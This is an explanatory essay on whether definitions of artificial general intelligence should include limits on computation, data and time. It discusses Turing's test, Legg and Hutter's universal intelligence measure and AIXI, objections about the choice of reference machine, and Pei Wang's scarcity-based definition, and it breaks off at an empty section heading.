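# Should a definition of artificial general intelligence include limits on computing power, data and time?

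## What the dispute is about, and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad competence, usually set at about the level of a human being. Unlike a program that only plays chess, an AGI could also draft a contract, find the fault in an engine design and learn an unfamiliar game. Definitions of AGI differ, among other things, in how they treat resources. Some researchers define general intelligence by how well a system performs, however much computing power, data or time it uses. Others hold that coping with limited resources is part of what intelligence is. Still others think that a claim of general intelligence is meaningless unless it states the limits on computing power, data and time that the system worked within.

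The choice matters outside philosophy. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple query. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that the executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived gave no definition of it.

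### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). It described AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for a person in nearly any industrial or military operation. The systems would not have to be conscious. Gubrud wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology and was interested in whether machines could replace people in jobs such as running a factory or planning a battle. The oldest definition on record therefore includes speed, though it gives no figure.

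The phrase did not spread from there. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and needed something better than their provisional title, "Real AI". Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion. The name suited researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

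Goertzel was never quite happy with the word "general", since every real system will be better at some problems than at others. A system's breadth, the range of problems it can handle, is also different from its level, which is how well it handles them. Musser compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. As people ordinarily use the words, neither breadth nor level takes into account how much computing power, data or time a system needs.

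### Turing's test and behavioural definitions

The practice of judging machines by performance alone is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the version played by people, an interrogator in a separate room exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

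Turing's imitation game is the model for behavioural definitions, which consider only what a system does in response to its inputs, not how it does it. The interrogator sees only typed words. Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but is so unlike human thinking that it loses the game. He called this objection very strong, but it does not apply to a machine that wins. The scale of AGI levels that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 follows the same behavioural approach. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, told Scientific American that they had deliberately graded what a system can do and set aside how it does it.

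An interrogator in a behavioural test can observe how long a machine takes to reply, but not how much memory it has, how much computation it used or how much text it learned from. Two of Turing's sample replies come with delays, about 30 seconds to add 34957 to 70764 and 15 seconds to find a chess move. He also remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. A definition can therefore set a time limit and still be behavioural, but a limit on computation or training data needs an extra clause about the machine's workings or history.

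Turing set no specific limits on resources when he asked whether a digital computer could, in principle, play the game. He assumed it would have adequate storage, suitably increased speed and the right program. A few paragraphs later, he forecast that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes. That storage capacity is roughly six thousand times that of the Manchester computer of his day, which held about 165,000 binary digits.

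### The kinds of resource

"Computing power" can mean at least two things: the computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, using a large body of data, before the model is put to use. The developer does this once, and every later user benefits. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, takes computation for every task. Some systems need a lot of computation to train but little to run. Others need a lot to run because they work through long chains of reasoning or attempt each problem many times.

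Memory is the space a system has for storing information, and data is the experience it learns from. Elapsed time is measured by a clock and can fall even when the amount of computation doesn't. A thousand processors working in parallel may finish in an hour what would take one processor six weeks, but they perform no fewer steps in total. Money is a convenient measure because it combines several of these resources into one figure, but prices change, so ten dollars buys different amounts of computation in different years.

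A resource budget is the set of limits within which a system must work. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, treats it as five numbers that cap computation, memory, samples of experience, clock time and calls to outside tools such as a search engine. Because the list has only one limit on computation, anyone who uses it still has to say how much of the training that limit covers.

Researchers who work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, have needed further distinctions. *BAGEN* (2026) separates an agent's internal budget, the computation its reasoning uses, from its external budget, the resources it uses up in its surroundings. An agent that manages a shop might use little computation but fill the warehouse with goods that don't sell. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that a budget can also limit risk,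 meaning the probability of an irreversible error.

These resources can substitute for one another. A system that stores its answers uses more memory but less computation, and one that has seen more examples may need less reasoning when it does a task. So a single figure rarely describes all the resources a system used.

### What computers cannot do, and what they cannot finish

A problem is computable if some program gives the right answer in every case and then stops, however long that takes. The best-known incomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide, given any program and its input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this for all cases. Suppose such a decider existed. Then someone could write a program that uses the decider to predict whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. The prediction would be wrong,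 so no such decider can exist. Faster hardware and more memory do not change this.

Plenty of computable problems are out of reach for a humbler reason, which is that the work takes too long. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes what a machine can decide in principle from what it can decide in practice, and the usual dividing line is the rate at which the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, $n$. Growth is polynomial if the steps increase no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$. Multiplying two $n$-digit numbers by the school method is like this. Growth is exponential if each addition to $n$ multiplies the steps. Trying every setting of a panel of $n$ on-off switches takes $2^n$ steps, so one more switch doubles the work. For a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the difference looks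 like this:

| Size $n$ | $n^2$ steps | Time | $2^n$ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 40 trillion years |

For comparison, the universe is about 14 billion years old. A faster computer helps surprisingly little with the right-hand columns. If the number of steps grows as $n^2$, a computer a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times as large in the same time. If the number of steps grows as $2^n$, that computer can only increase the problem size by about ten, for example from 50 to 60.

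Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that gaps this wide are differences in kind. His example, from a letter the logician Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956, is the problem of deciding whether a given mathematical statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer can solve it by checking every string of that length, about $2^n$ of them. If $n$ is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ends. With unlimited computing power and time, this search is a complete method for finding proofs, but it is useless on any machine that anyone could build. Much of the disagreement about general intelligence is over whether a system that works by such a search should count as generally intelligent.

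The dividing line is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Aaronson notes that an exponential algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps would in practice beat a polynomial one taking $n^{10000}$. The growth rates also usually describe the worst case, which may be rare. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, uses Tetris as an example. Mathematicians have shown how to translate very hard logic problems into sequences of Tetris blocks, so perfect play is probably infeasible for some sequences. This doesn't show how hard it is to play nearly perfectly with the random blocks of an ordinary game. People handle many problems of this sort competently, though with mistakes. Mole concludes that an explanation of intelligence has to cover the bounds a creature works within as well as what it manages to do.

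### Three machines with the same answers

One way to compare the positions is to ask which of three invented machines is generally intelligent. All three take an examination in law, medicine, engineering and any other subject the examiners choose, and all three give the same correct answers. The first machine, Hour, takes an hour over each answer, which costs ten dollars. The second, Millennium, takes a thousand years. The third, Table, looks up each answer in a table that somebody filled in beforehand.

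The answer sheets are identical, so anyone who defines intelligence by success across many tasks, without considering the resources used, must count Millennium as intelligent if they count Hour. They seem bound to count Table as well, and critics have used this consequence to argue against behavioural definitions. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known measure based on success across tasks, which scores an agent's success regardless of how much computation it uses.

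Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, requires an intelligent system to be finite, to work in real time and to accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. Millennium fails this standard because it is too slow, and Table fails because it can answer only what somebody foresaw. Hour might qualify, but the examination results do not show how it copes when it is short of knowledge or time.

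According to Majumdar, the question is incomplete unless it specifies a budget, which tasks count and how often each comes up. Hour and Table pass with a day and a hundred dollars for each question, but only Table passes with thirty seconds. A cap on memory may rule out Table too, since the number of possible questions grows exponentially with their length.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, measures how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. For him, the examination leaves out the important part, which is what each machine had to start with. If Hour's developers had trained it on the examiners' own answers, its result would be hardly more impressive than Table's. Mole argues similarly about computation that machines are always good at looking up answers, even those they would be bad at working out. Table's speed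 therefore shows little about how hard the questions are, because somebody else worked out the answers earlier.

A definition can also measure machines against the price of human labour. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites surveys that asked experts when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Hour meets the cost part of that standard wherever a professional charges more than ten dollars for the same answer. Millennium is useless to any employer, and whether Table meets the cost part depends on how much it cost to fill in the table.

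### What the word should mean, and what to study

All these verdicts rest on the same facts about the machines. Aguilera Briones describes the rival definitions of AGI as measuring different quantities, rather than giving different estimates of the same one, and tested them on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance but not under one based on learning efficiency. Under an economic definition, it could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a finding. It does show how a claim can leave limits on resources unstated, since "better than the average human" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what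 conditions of access and effort.

If two people agree about Hour's speed, price and answers, and disagree only about whether to call it an AGI, they are disagreeing about a word. They can still argue about which usage is clearer or less likely to mislead, but no further test of Hour will settle the matter. A test could settle a disagreement about whether Hour could learn an unfamiliar job within a week.

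What researchers should study is another separate question. Turing asked whether his game was "a worthy one to investigate" separately from whether a machine could win it. Aaronson is giving advice about research when he writes that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, and that the real question is which of them are feasible. Someone could take that advice, work on efficient algorithms, and still use "intelligence" to mean performance regardless of the resources used. A researcher could also insist that intelligence means coping with scarcity, yet study a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power as a standard against which to compare limited ones. A theorem about unlimited agents can therefore be useful without proving that the definition of intelligence should ignore resource limits, and being unable to build such an agent doesn't prove the theorem is useless.

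## Defining intelligence without resource limits: Legg and Hutter

The best-known attempt to define intelligence without mentioning resources is Legg and Hutter's formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one phrase, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of the phrase mathematically and called the result universal intelligence.

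### Agent, environment and reward

An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a dog or a person at a keyboard. In each round, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The tester sets goals only through the rewards, because an arbitrary machine may not understand instructions. Animal trainers use food for the same reason.

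One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a guessing game. Somebody tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing none or always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch.

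The agent is a function, written $\pi$, that takes the whole history of the exchange and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The definition does not limit how the function arrives at its answer, so it does not limit computing power. Legg and Hutter allow the agent to be an algorithm, a human pushing buttons, or even a function that no computer can evaluate. Clock time is also unlimited, because the environment waits for the agent to act. An agent that takes a thousand years over each move collects the same rewards as one that replies at once. On the examination described earlier, Hour, Millennium and Table all compute the same function, so the formula gives them the same score.

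The agent's value in an environment $\mu$ is the total reward it can expect there:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward in round $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ is the expected value. Researchers usually keep such a sum finite by shrinking each reward by a fixed percentage per round. Legg and Hutter rejected this because it builds in a planning horizon. If rewards shrink by 5 per cent a round, an agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead, but some tasks require planning further ahead. They wanted a single definition, with no setting that users could choose differently, so they admitted only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

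### Weighting the environments

The formula covers every computable environment that meets this condition. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already measure a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence.

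To measure simplicity they used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\,\ell(p) : U(p) = x\,\}$$

In this expression, $p$ is a program written in 0s and 1s, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U$ is the reference machine, the computer that runs it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but a string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it.

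The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, just as each extra digit halves the chance of typing a program by tossing coins. Universal intelligence is the sum of the agent's values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of admissible environments. Complexity is different from difficulty. An environment could have very intricate rules and still pay the maximum reward whatever the agent does, which would make it complex and easy.

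### A worked example

Suppose there were only three environments, Button, Slide and Chess. In Button, the agent presses one of two buttons each round. The left one gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, and the right one gives nothing. In Slide, which comes from Legg and Hutter's paper, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest, for a reward of $2^{-k-4}$ in round $k$, or climb, for no reward. In the round after climbing, it slides down and receives $2^{-k}$, whatever it does. An agent that always rests receives 1/16 in total, and one that climbs at every opportunity receives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on, which adds up to 1/3. In Chess, the agent receives 1 for a win.

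Suppose the complexities are 3, 5 and 20 bits. These figures are invented, and a real program for the rules of chess would be much longer than 20 bits.

The four agents are based on ones in the paper. The random agent chooses every action at random. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, wins at chess and, in this example, acts at random in everything else. The simple learner records how much reward each action has brought, takes the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The planner does the same but adds up the next two rewards before choosing. The example assumes that the simple learner and the planner have already had some practice.

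| Agent | Button (weight 1/8) | Slide (weight 1/32) | Chess (weight about 0.000001) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.0695 |
| Deep Blue | 0.500 | 0.225 | 1 | 0.0695 |
| Simple learner | 0.950 | 0.082 | 0 | 0.1213 |
| Planner | 0.950 | 0.324 | 0 | 0.1289 |

The simple learner's score, for example, is 0.950 × 1/8 + 0.082 × 1/32. Deep Blue's mastery of chess adds less than a millionth to its score, so the simple learner, which can pick up any easy pattern, scores far higher. Legg and Hutter reach the same ranking by argument, without numbers, and say it is the order one would want from a measure of general intelligence. The random agent does better than the simple learner on Slide, since it sometimes climbs by accident, but scores lower overall. Neither the table nor the formula includes running time or computation.

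### AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score

Hutter had already described the agent that maximises this sum, which he called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each round it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what just happened, so hypotheses that predict badly end up counting for little. It then works through every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

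AIXI doesn't win in every environment, and Legg and Hutter use an example to explain why it shouldn't. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but the man shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed on the evidence so far, and AIXI makes that choice given its starting weights.

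No computer can run AIXI, because it relies on the Kolmogorov complexity of each environment. Finding that complexity requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify them all (the halting problem). Even if the complexities were known, working through all the possible futures would take far too long. AIXI is therefore an unbounded agent, meaning one with unlimited computing power and memory, although Hutter also defined a time-bounded version that a computer could run in principle.

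### The argument that a resource clause is "either superfluous, or wrong"

Legg and Hutter knew that other researchers had included efficiency in their definitions. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. They replied that such a clause is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computation is an unavoidable part of reality, as it seems to be, every real system has limits and the definition need not mention them. If not, somebody might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computation, and it would be odd to say that the astonishing machines built with it were not intelligent.

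Legg and Hutter gave the example of a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. Nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. People don't normally adjust their judgments of intelligence for the resources used.

Legg and Hutter made a similar objection to a definition by W. D. Smith that included only problems solvable in polynomial time. They wrote that if a breakthrough let some agents solve harder problems as well, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

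Legg and Hutter use an analogy with randomness to defend their definition against the objection that it is useless because no one can compute it. In the strict sense, an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity. No one can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run statistical tests. If passing those tests were the definition of randomness, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define the ideal and keep improving the tests.

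Legg and Hutter conceded that efficiency is a key goal of AI research, which ought to look for the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. They also conceded that their formula, though it ignores computation, does take account of how quickly an agent learns from data. The effect is strong in the game of Button, where seven eighths of the reward is gone after three rounds, so an agent that needs three rounds to find the right button can earn at most the remaining 1/8. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that lucky early moves in simple environments may also count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones.

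### Whether the dilemma holds

If limits are unavoidable, a clause that says only "the system has finite resources" is true of every machine, so the charge that it is superfluous is fair. The charge doesn't apply to a clause that requires a system to succeed within a specific budget, because such a clause can distinguish between machines. For example, Hour and Millennium both have finite resources, but a definition that allows one day per answer includes Hour and excludes Millennium.

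In the formula, the environment does not change until the machine acts, so a slow machine can score as well as a fast one. A defender therefore can't argue that a measure of success already covers speed because slow machines fail in practice. The formula could be adapted by letting each round last, say, one second and treating a machine that is still thinking at the end as having done nothing. Slow machines would then earn less reward, but somebody would have to choose the length of the round, which would set a resource limit.

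The test could not be run without limits. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, generated random programs in a tiny programming language called BF, used each one as an environment and averaged each agent's rewards. Because some programs never finish, Legg and Veness gave each one 1,000 steps per round and discarded those that ran over. Their most advanced agent, MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI, scored highest with 100,000 rounds in each environment but lost first place with fewer rounds, because its complex model of the world was slow to learn. The order of the other agents did not change. In another experiment, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently as they let it simulate more possible futures before each move.

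A measured score for any real program of this kind therefore applies to a particular amount of experience and computation. Legg and Hutter can accept this and still count a higher score achieved with more computation as a valid score. The results don't settle what intelligence is, but they show that people who compare real machines need to know how much experience and computation each one had, whichever definition they hold.

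If someone did discover a vastly more powerful form of computation, the new machines would be a serious counterexample to any definition that requires scarce resources. One such definition is "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which Wang defends in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* because of the cognitive phenomena it explains. The machines would be much less of a problem for a definition that sets a maximum on resources. A limit on time or money would not exclude them, since they would do the same work faster or more cheaply. A limit on the number of computational steps might exclude some of them, in which case the objection would hold.

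A rat with human abilities presumably learns from about as much experience as a person and answers about as fast, so only its brain size differs. The example is good evidence that intelligence isn't ability divided by hardware, but it doesn't show that time is irrelevant. Fewer people would be happy to call the rat the equal of a human if it needed a thousand years to answer each question.

Legg and Hutter lean this way themselves when they discuss how long an agent should have to learn a task. They say that solving a problem in the very long run may take little intelligence, because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. They mean attempts made in the environment. An agent that tries a million keys in a lock uses a million rounds, while an agent that simulates a million keys before touching the lock uses one. Their formula penalises only the first kind of brute force, and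 it is not obvious why a definition of intelligence should treat the two differently.

The analogy with randomness supports defining an ideal that nobody can compute, but it doesn't determine which ideal to choose. Cryptographers also use the concept of pseudorandomness, which describes digits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. This concept includes a limit on computation and is still a precise mathematical ideal. A definition of intelligence could have the same form. Legg and Hutter suggest something close to this for the environments in a practical test, where they would replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time. They reason that people wouldn't usually call a short program simple if it took an enormous time to run.

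### Dependence on the reference machine

Another objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the reference machine $U$, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translating program, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant. But the weights are powers of two, so a constant of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

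Hibbard proved that this is enough to rig the score. Pick any environment $\mu$ and any small number $\varepsilon$. There is a reference machine for which every agent's score satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2} V_\mu^\pi \;\le\; \Upsilon(\pi) \;<\; \tfrac{1}{2} V_\mu^\pi + \varepsilon$$

so that performance in that one environment decides almost everything. The construction is short. Take an ordinary machine and alter it so that the one-digit program "1" runs the chosen environment, while every ordinary program works only with a long row of 0s in front of it. In the worked example, let "1" run Chess and require ten 0s in front of everything else. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and the weights of Button and Slide shrink by a factor of 1,024. Deep Blue scores 0.5001 and the planner 0.0001.

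The problem also affects AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, built a reference machine whose weights, which they call the dogmatic prior, strongly favour a single environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. An AIXI that starts with these weights follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience doesn't correct its belief that deviating ends all reward, because an agent that never deviates never sees evidence that deviating is safe.

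An AIXI built on one reference machine can therefore score arbitrarily close to the minimum when another machine sets the weights. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They also prove that, on any reference machine, a finite table of AIXI's first moves can score arbitrarily close to AIXI itself. This result would not trouble Legg and Hutter, who wrote in 2007 that they do not care if a successful machine is a giant lookup table.

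There are several replies, but none is complete. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this dependence on the reference machine in 2007 and proposed allowing only simple ones. They expected that switching between simple machines would matter little for highly capable agents. Legg and Veness tested a small part of this. They changed the number of symbols available to BF, reversed the order of observations and rewards, and raised the limit on steps, and the agents' results stayed qualitatively the same. But these were minor variations on a single machine, and Legg and Veness described their support for the claim as one data point.

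One attempt to find a natural reference machine started from how easily universal machines can simulate each other and looked for a stable set of probabilities over all of them, but no such set exists. Leike and Hutter argue that banning any machine that needs a long translating program to imitate an ordinary one still leaves the question of which machine is ordinary. Their own results suggest that the ban would also be weak, since with $\varepsilon$ set at a thousandth, the machine behind their dogmatic prior needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the ordinary one.

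Even with a well-chosen machine, short programs get nearly all the weight. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost every environment is more complex than that. Drafting a contract or diagnosing an engine presumably needs a much longer description. But short programs can still be hard to understand. Legg and Veness reported that many of their BF environments about 30 symbols long seemed incomprehensible to them, and 30 symbols come to only about 100 bits if each takes a little over three.

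The objection weakens the argument that a resource budget would make intelligence relative to somebody's choice, though it doesn't show that a definition needs a resource clause. Legg and Hutter rejected fixed discounting of rewards because it left a setting for the user to choose. Their formula also requires the user to choose $U$, and a bad choice can reverse the ranking.

### The measure in *From AGI to ASI*

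Nineteen years later, the measure is still used, though more loosely. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a continuum of machine intelligence with AIXI as its endpoint in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose fourteen authors include Legg and Hutter. They say their use of the score is "not literal". They use it to think about what happens as the range of tasks grows, and to place AGI and superintelligence at different levels without fixing an exact threshold for either.

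Nobody could calculate those levels from the formula. In 2007 Legg and Hutter didn't know how a human would score. They wondered whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses. The 2026 report therefore defines AGI separately, as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't mention time, cost or computing power.

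Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, and experts who could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer would never lose. The ASI must reliably do better than these experts and finish at least ten times faster, which gives it about a year. Two researchers who had called resource clauses superfluous or wrong therefore co-wrote a description of superintelligence that includes a time limit. This doesn't contradict their earlier view, because they offered the comparison as a rough guide and not as an account of what intelligence is, but they evidently found a time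 limit useful for helping readers picture a particular machine.

In their account, a real system's place on the continuum depends on both its algorithm and how much computation it has. AIXI itself cannot be computed, but some algorithms approximate it from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computation and running time. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step up in intelligence, so they are of more theoretical than practical interest. AIXI is a method of learning, so Genewein and colleagues would compare it with the whole procedure that trains a language model. For a fair comparison with a finished model, AIXI would first need the same training data, because the model has already learned from it.

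## Making scarcity part of the definition: Pei Wang

Legg and Hutter rejected definitions that mentioned resources, including Pei Wang's. Since 1995 Wang has defined intelligence as the capacity of an information system "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Wang's definition grew out of a contrast between conventional programs, which follow a method their designers have already judged correct, and minds, which do their best with whatever they have. He calls the first approach computation and divides it into three steps. The programmer states the problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm that carries out the mapping, and runs it on a machine with enough time and memory. Any of these steps can fail. Nobody can state "bring up a child well" as a mapping, many well-stated problems have no known algorithm, and some known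 algorithms would take centuries to run. People still cope with such problems, if imperfectly, and Wang thinks this ability is intelligence.

### Finite, real-time and open

Wang spells out "insufficient knowledge and resources" as three requirements. The system must be finite, meaning its speed and memory are roughly fixed at any given time. That is true of every machine, but he also expects the system to manage its own limits. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he points out that when someone tries to save a file to a full disk, the user, rather than the computer, has to decide what to delete.

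The system must also work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, even when it is busy, and each comes with time pressure, perhaps a deadline or just "as soon as possible". A correct answer loses value as time passes and may be worthless by the time it arrives. Finally, the system must be open to tasks and information of any content, as long as they come in a form it can accept. For example, a system that reads English has to do something reasonable with an English sentence that contradicts its beliefs or asks for something it has never done.

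A machine's resources can be limited and still be enough for everything it attempts. *A General Theory of Intelligence* gives the example of an algorithm that takes three seconds to solve a problem. A user who stops it after two seconds usually gets nothing, and one who waits four seconds longer than necessary gets nothing extra. The algorithm has all the knowledge and time its one job requires, and it doesn't accept other problems as input. Wang thinks most AI systems also have limited but sufficient resources for the goals they attempt. Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, uses a weaker condition than Wang's, defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems "using limited resources", because many tasks become easy with unlimited computation. The three-second algorithm meets that condition but not Wang's requirement that resources be scarce.

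Engineers have partial remedies for shortages. An "anytime" algorithm keeps improving a rough answer and can return its best answer so far whenever someone interrupts it. Other systems delete old data to free memory. Wang objects that each remedy addresses one shortage and assumes that other resources are plentiful. With his own program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), he tries to address all the shortages together. He says NARS works on many tasks at once and divides its time among them according to priorities that it revises with experience. The beliefs it uses to answer a question depend on its state at that moment, so it may give a different answer if someone asks the same question again.

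Wang also uses "adapt" in a special sense, to refer to the attempt rather than the result. A system that changes its behaviour in response to experience has adapted even if the future turns out differently and the change makes things worse. He doesn't think intelligence is always the best tool, either. In a stable environment a fixed routine is simpler and more efficient, and in a chaotic one nothing works. Intelligence is useful in between, where things change slowly enough for the past to be some guide.

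### The reply to Legg and Hutter

In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang accepts that every theory, including his own, leaves out details, but he objects to leaving out a feature that makes the thing what it is. A physicist can ignore air resistance when working out how a cannonball falls, but not when explaining parachutes, which depend on it. Wang thinks AIXI similarly leaves out something essential to intelligence.

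The reply assumes that scarcity is a defining feature, which Legg and Hutter deny. Wang supports this assumption with two observations: every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and people don't usually call it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. The second observation is better support because people hesitate to call exhaustive search intelligent even when its answers are perfect, whereas examiners may set time limits only for convenience. Still, Legg and Hutter's example of the rat shows that ordinary usage doesn't count every resource. Wang says only that their definition differs from his, not that it is wrong.

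His other argument, which doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word, is that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not converge on an unlimited one as it gains resources. He gives no proof, but chess offers an illustration. A player who relies on rules of thumb because she can't calculate everything will, with more time, apply them to more positions. She will probably play better, but nothing guarantees that she will ever reach perfect play, which needs no rules of thumb. Other limited systems do move towards the ideal. For example, MC-AIXI's score rose as Legg and Veness let it simulate more futures. So a theorist has to check each case rather than assume that what holds for the unlimited agent also holds for a limited one.

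Wang also criticises what AIXI assumes about knowledge. AIXI treats the environment as a computable probability distribution, and he objects that the agent's actions can then change its rewards but not the environment. That isn't quite right, because only the environment's underlying rule is fixed. In the game of Slide, for example, an agent that climbs changes its position and what happens next. But AIXI does start with a list of hypotheses that is sure to include the true one, and a system open in Wang's sense has no such guarantee.

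### The "AI effect"

AI researchers often complain about the "AI effect", in which people stop counting something as AI as soon as a computer can do it. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls this "just fair", because before anyone has solved a problem, nobody has sufficient knowledge and resources for it, so solving it takes intelligence. Afterwards, a computer that runs the solution, such as a pocket calculator dividing two numbers, has everything it needs and is only computing.

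On this account, intelligence depends on how a system arrived at its solution. A program that worked out for itself how to play chess would have shown intelligence, even if other programs could already play. The drawback is that an examiner could not recognize this from the moves alone, since a program that only followed instructions might play the same games. The examiner would have to change the rules and see how each program responded.

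### The 2020 commentaries

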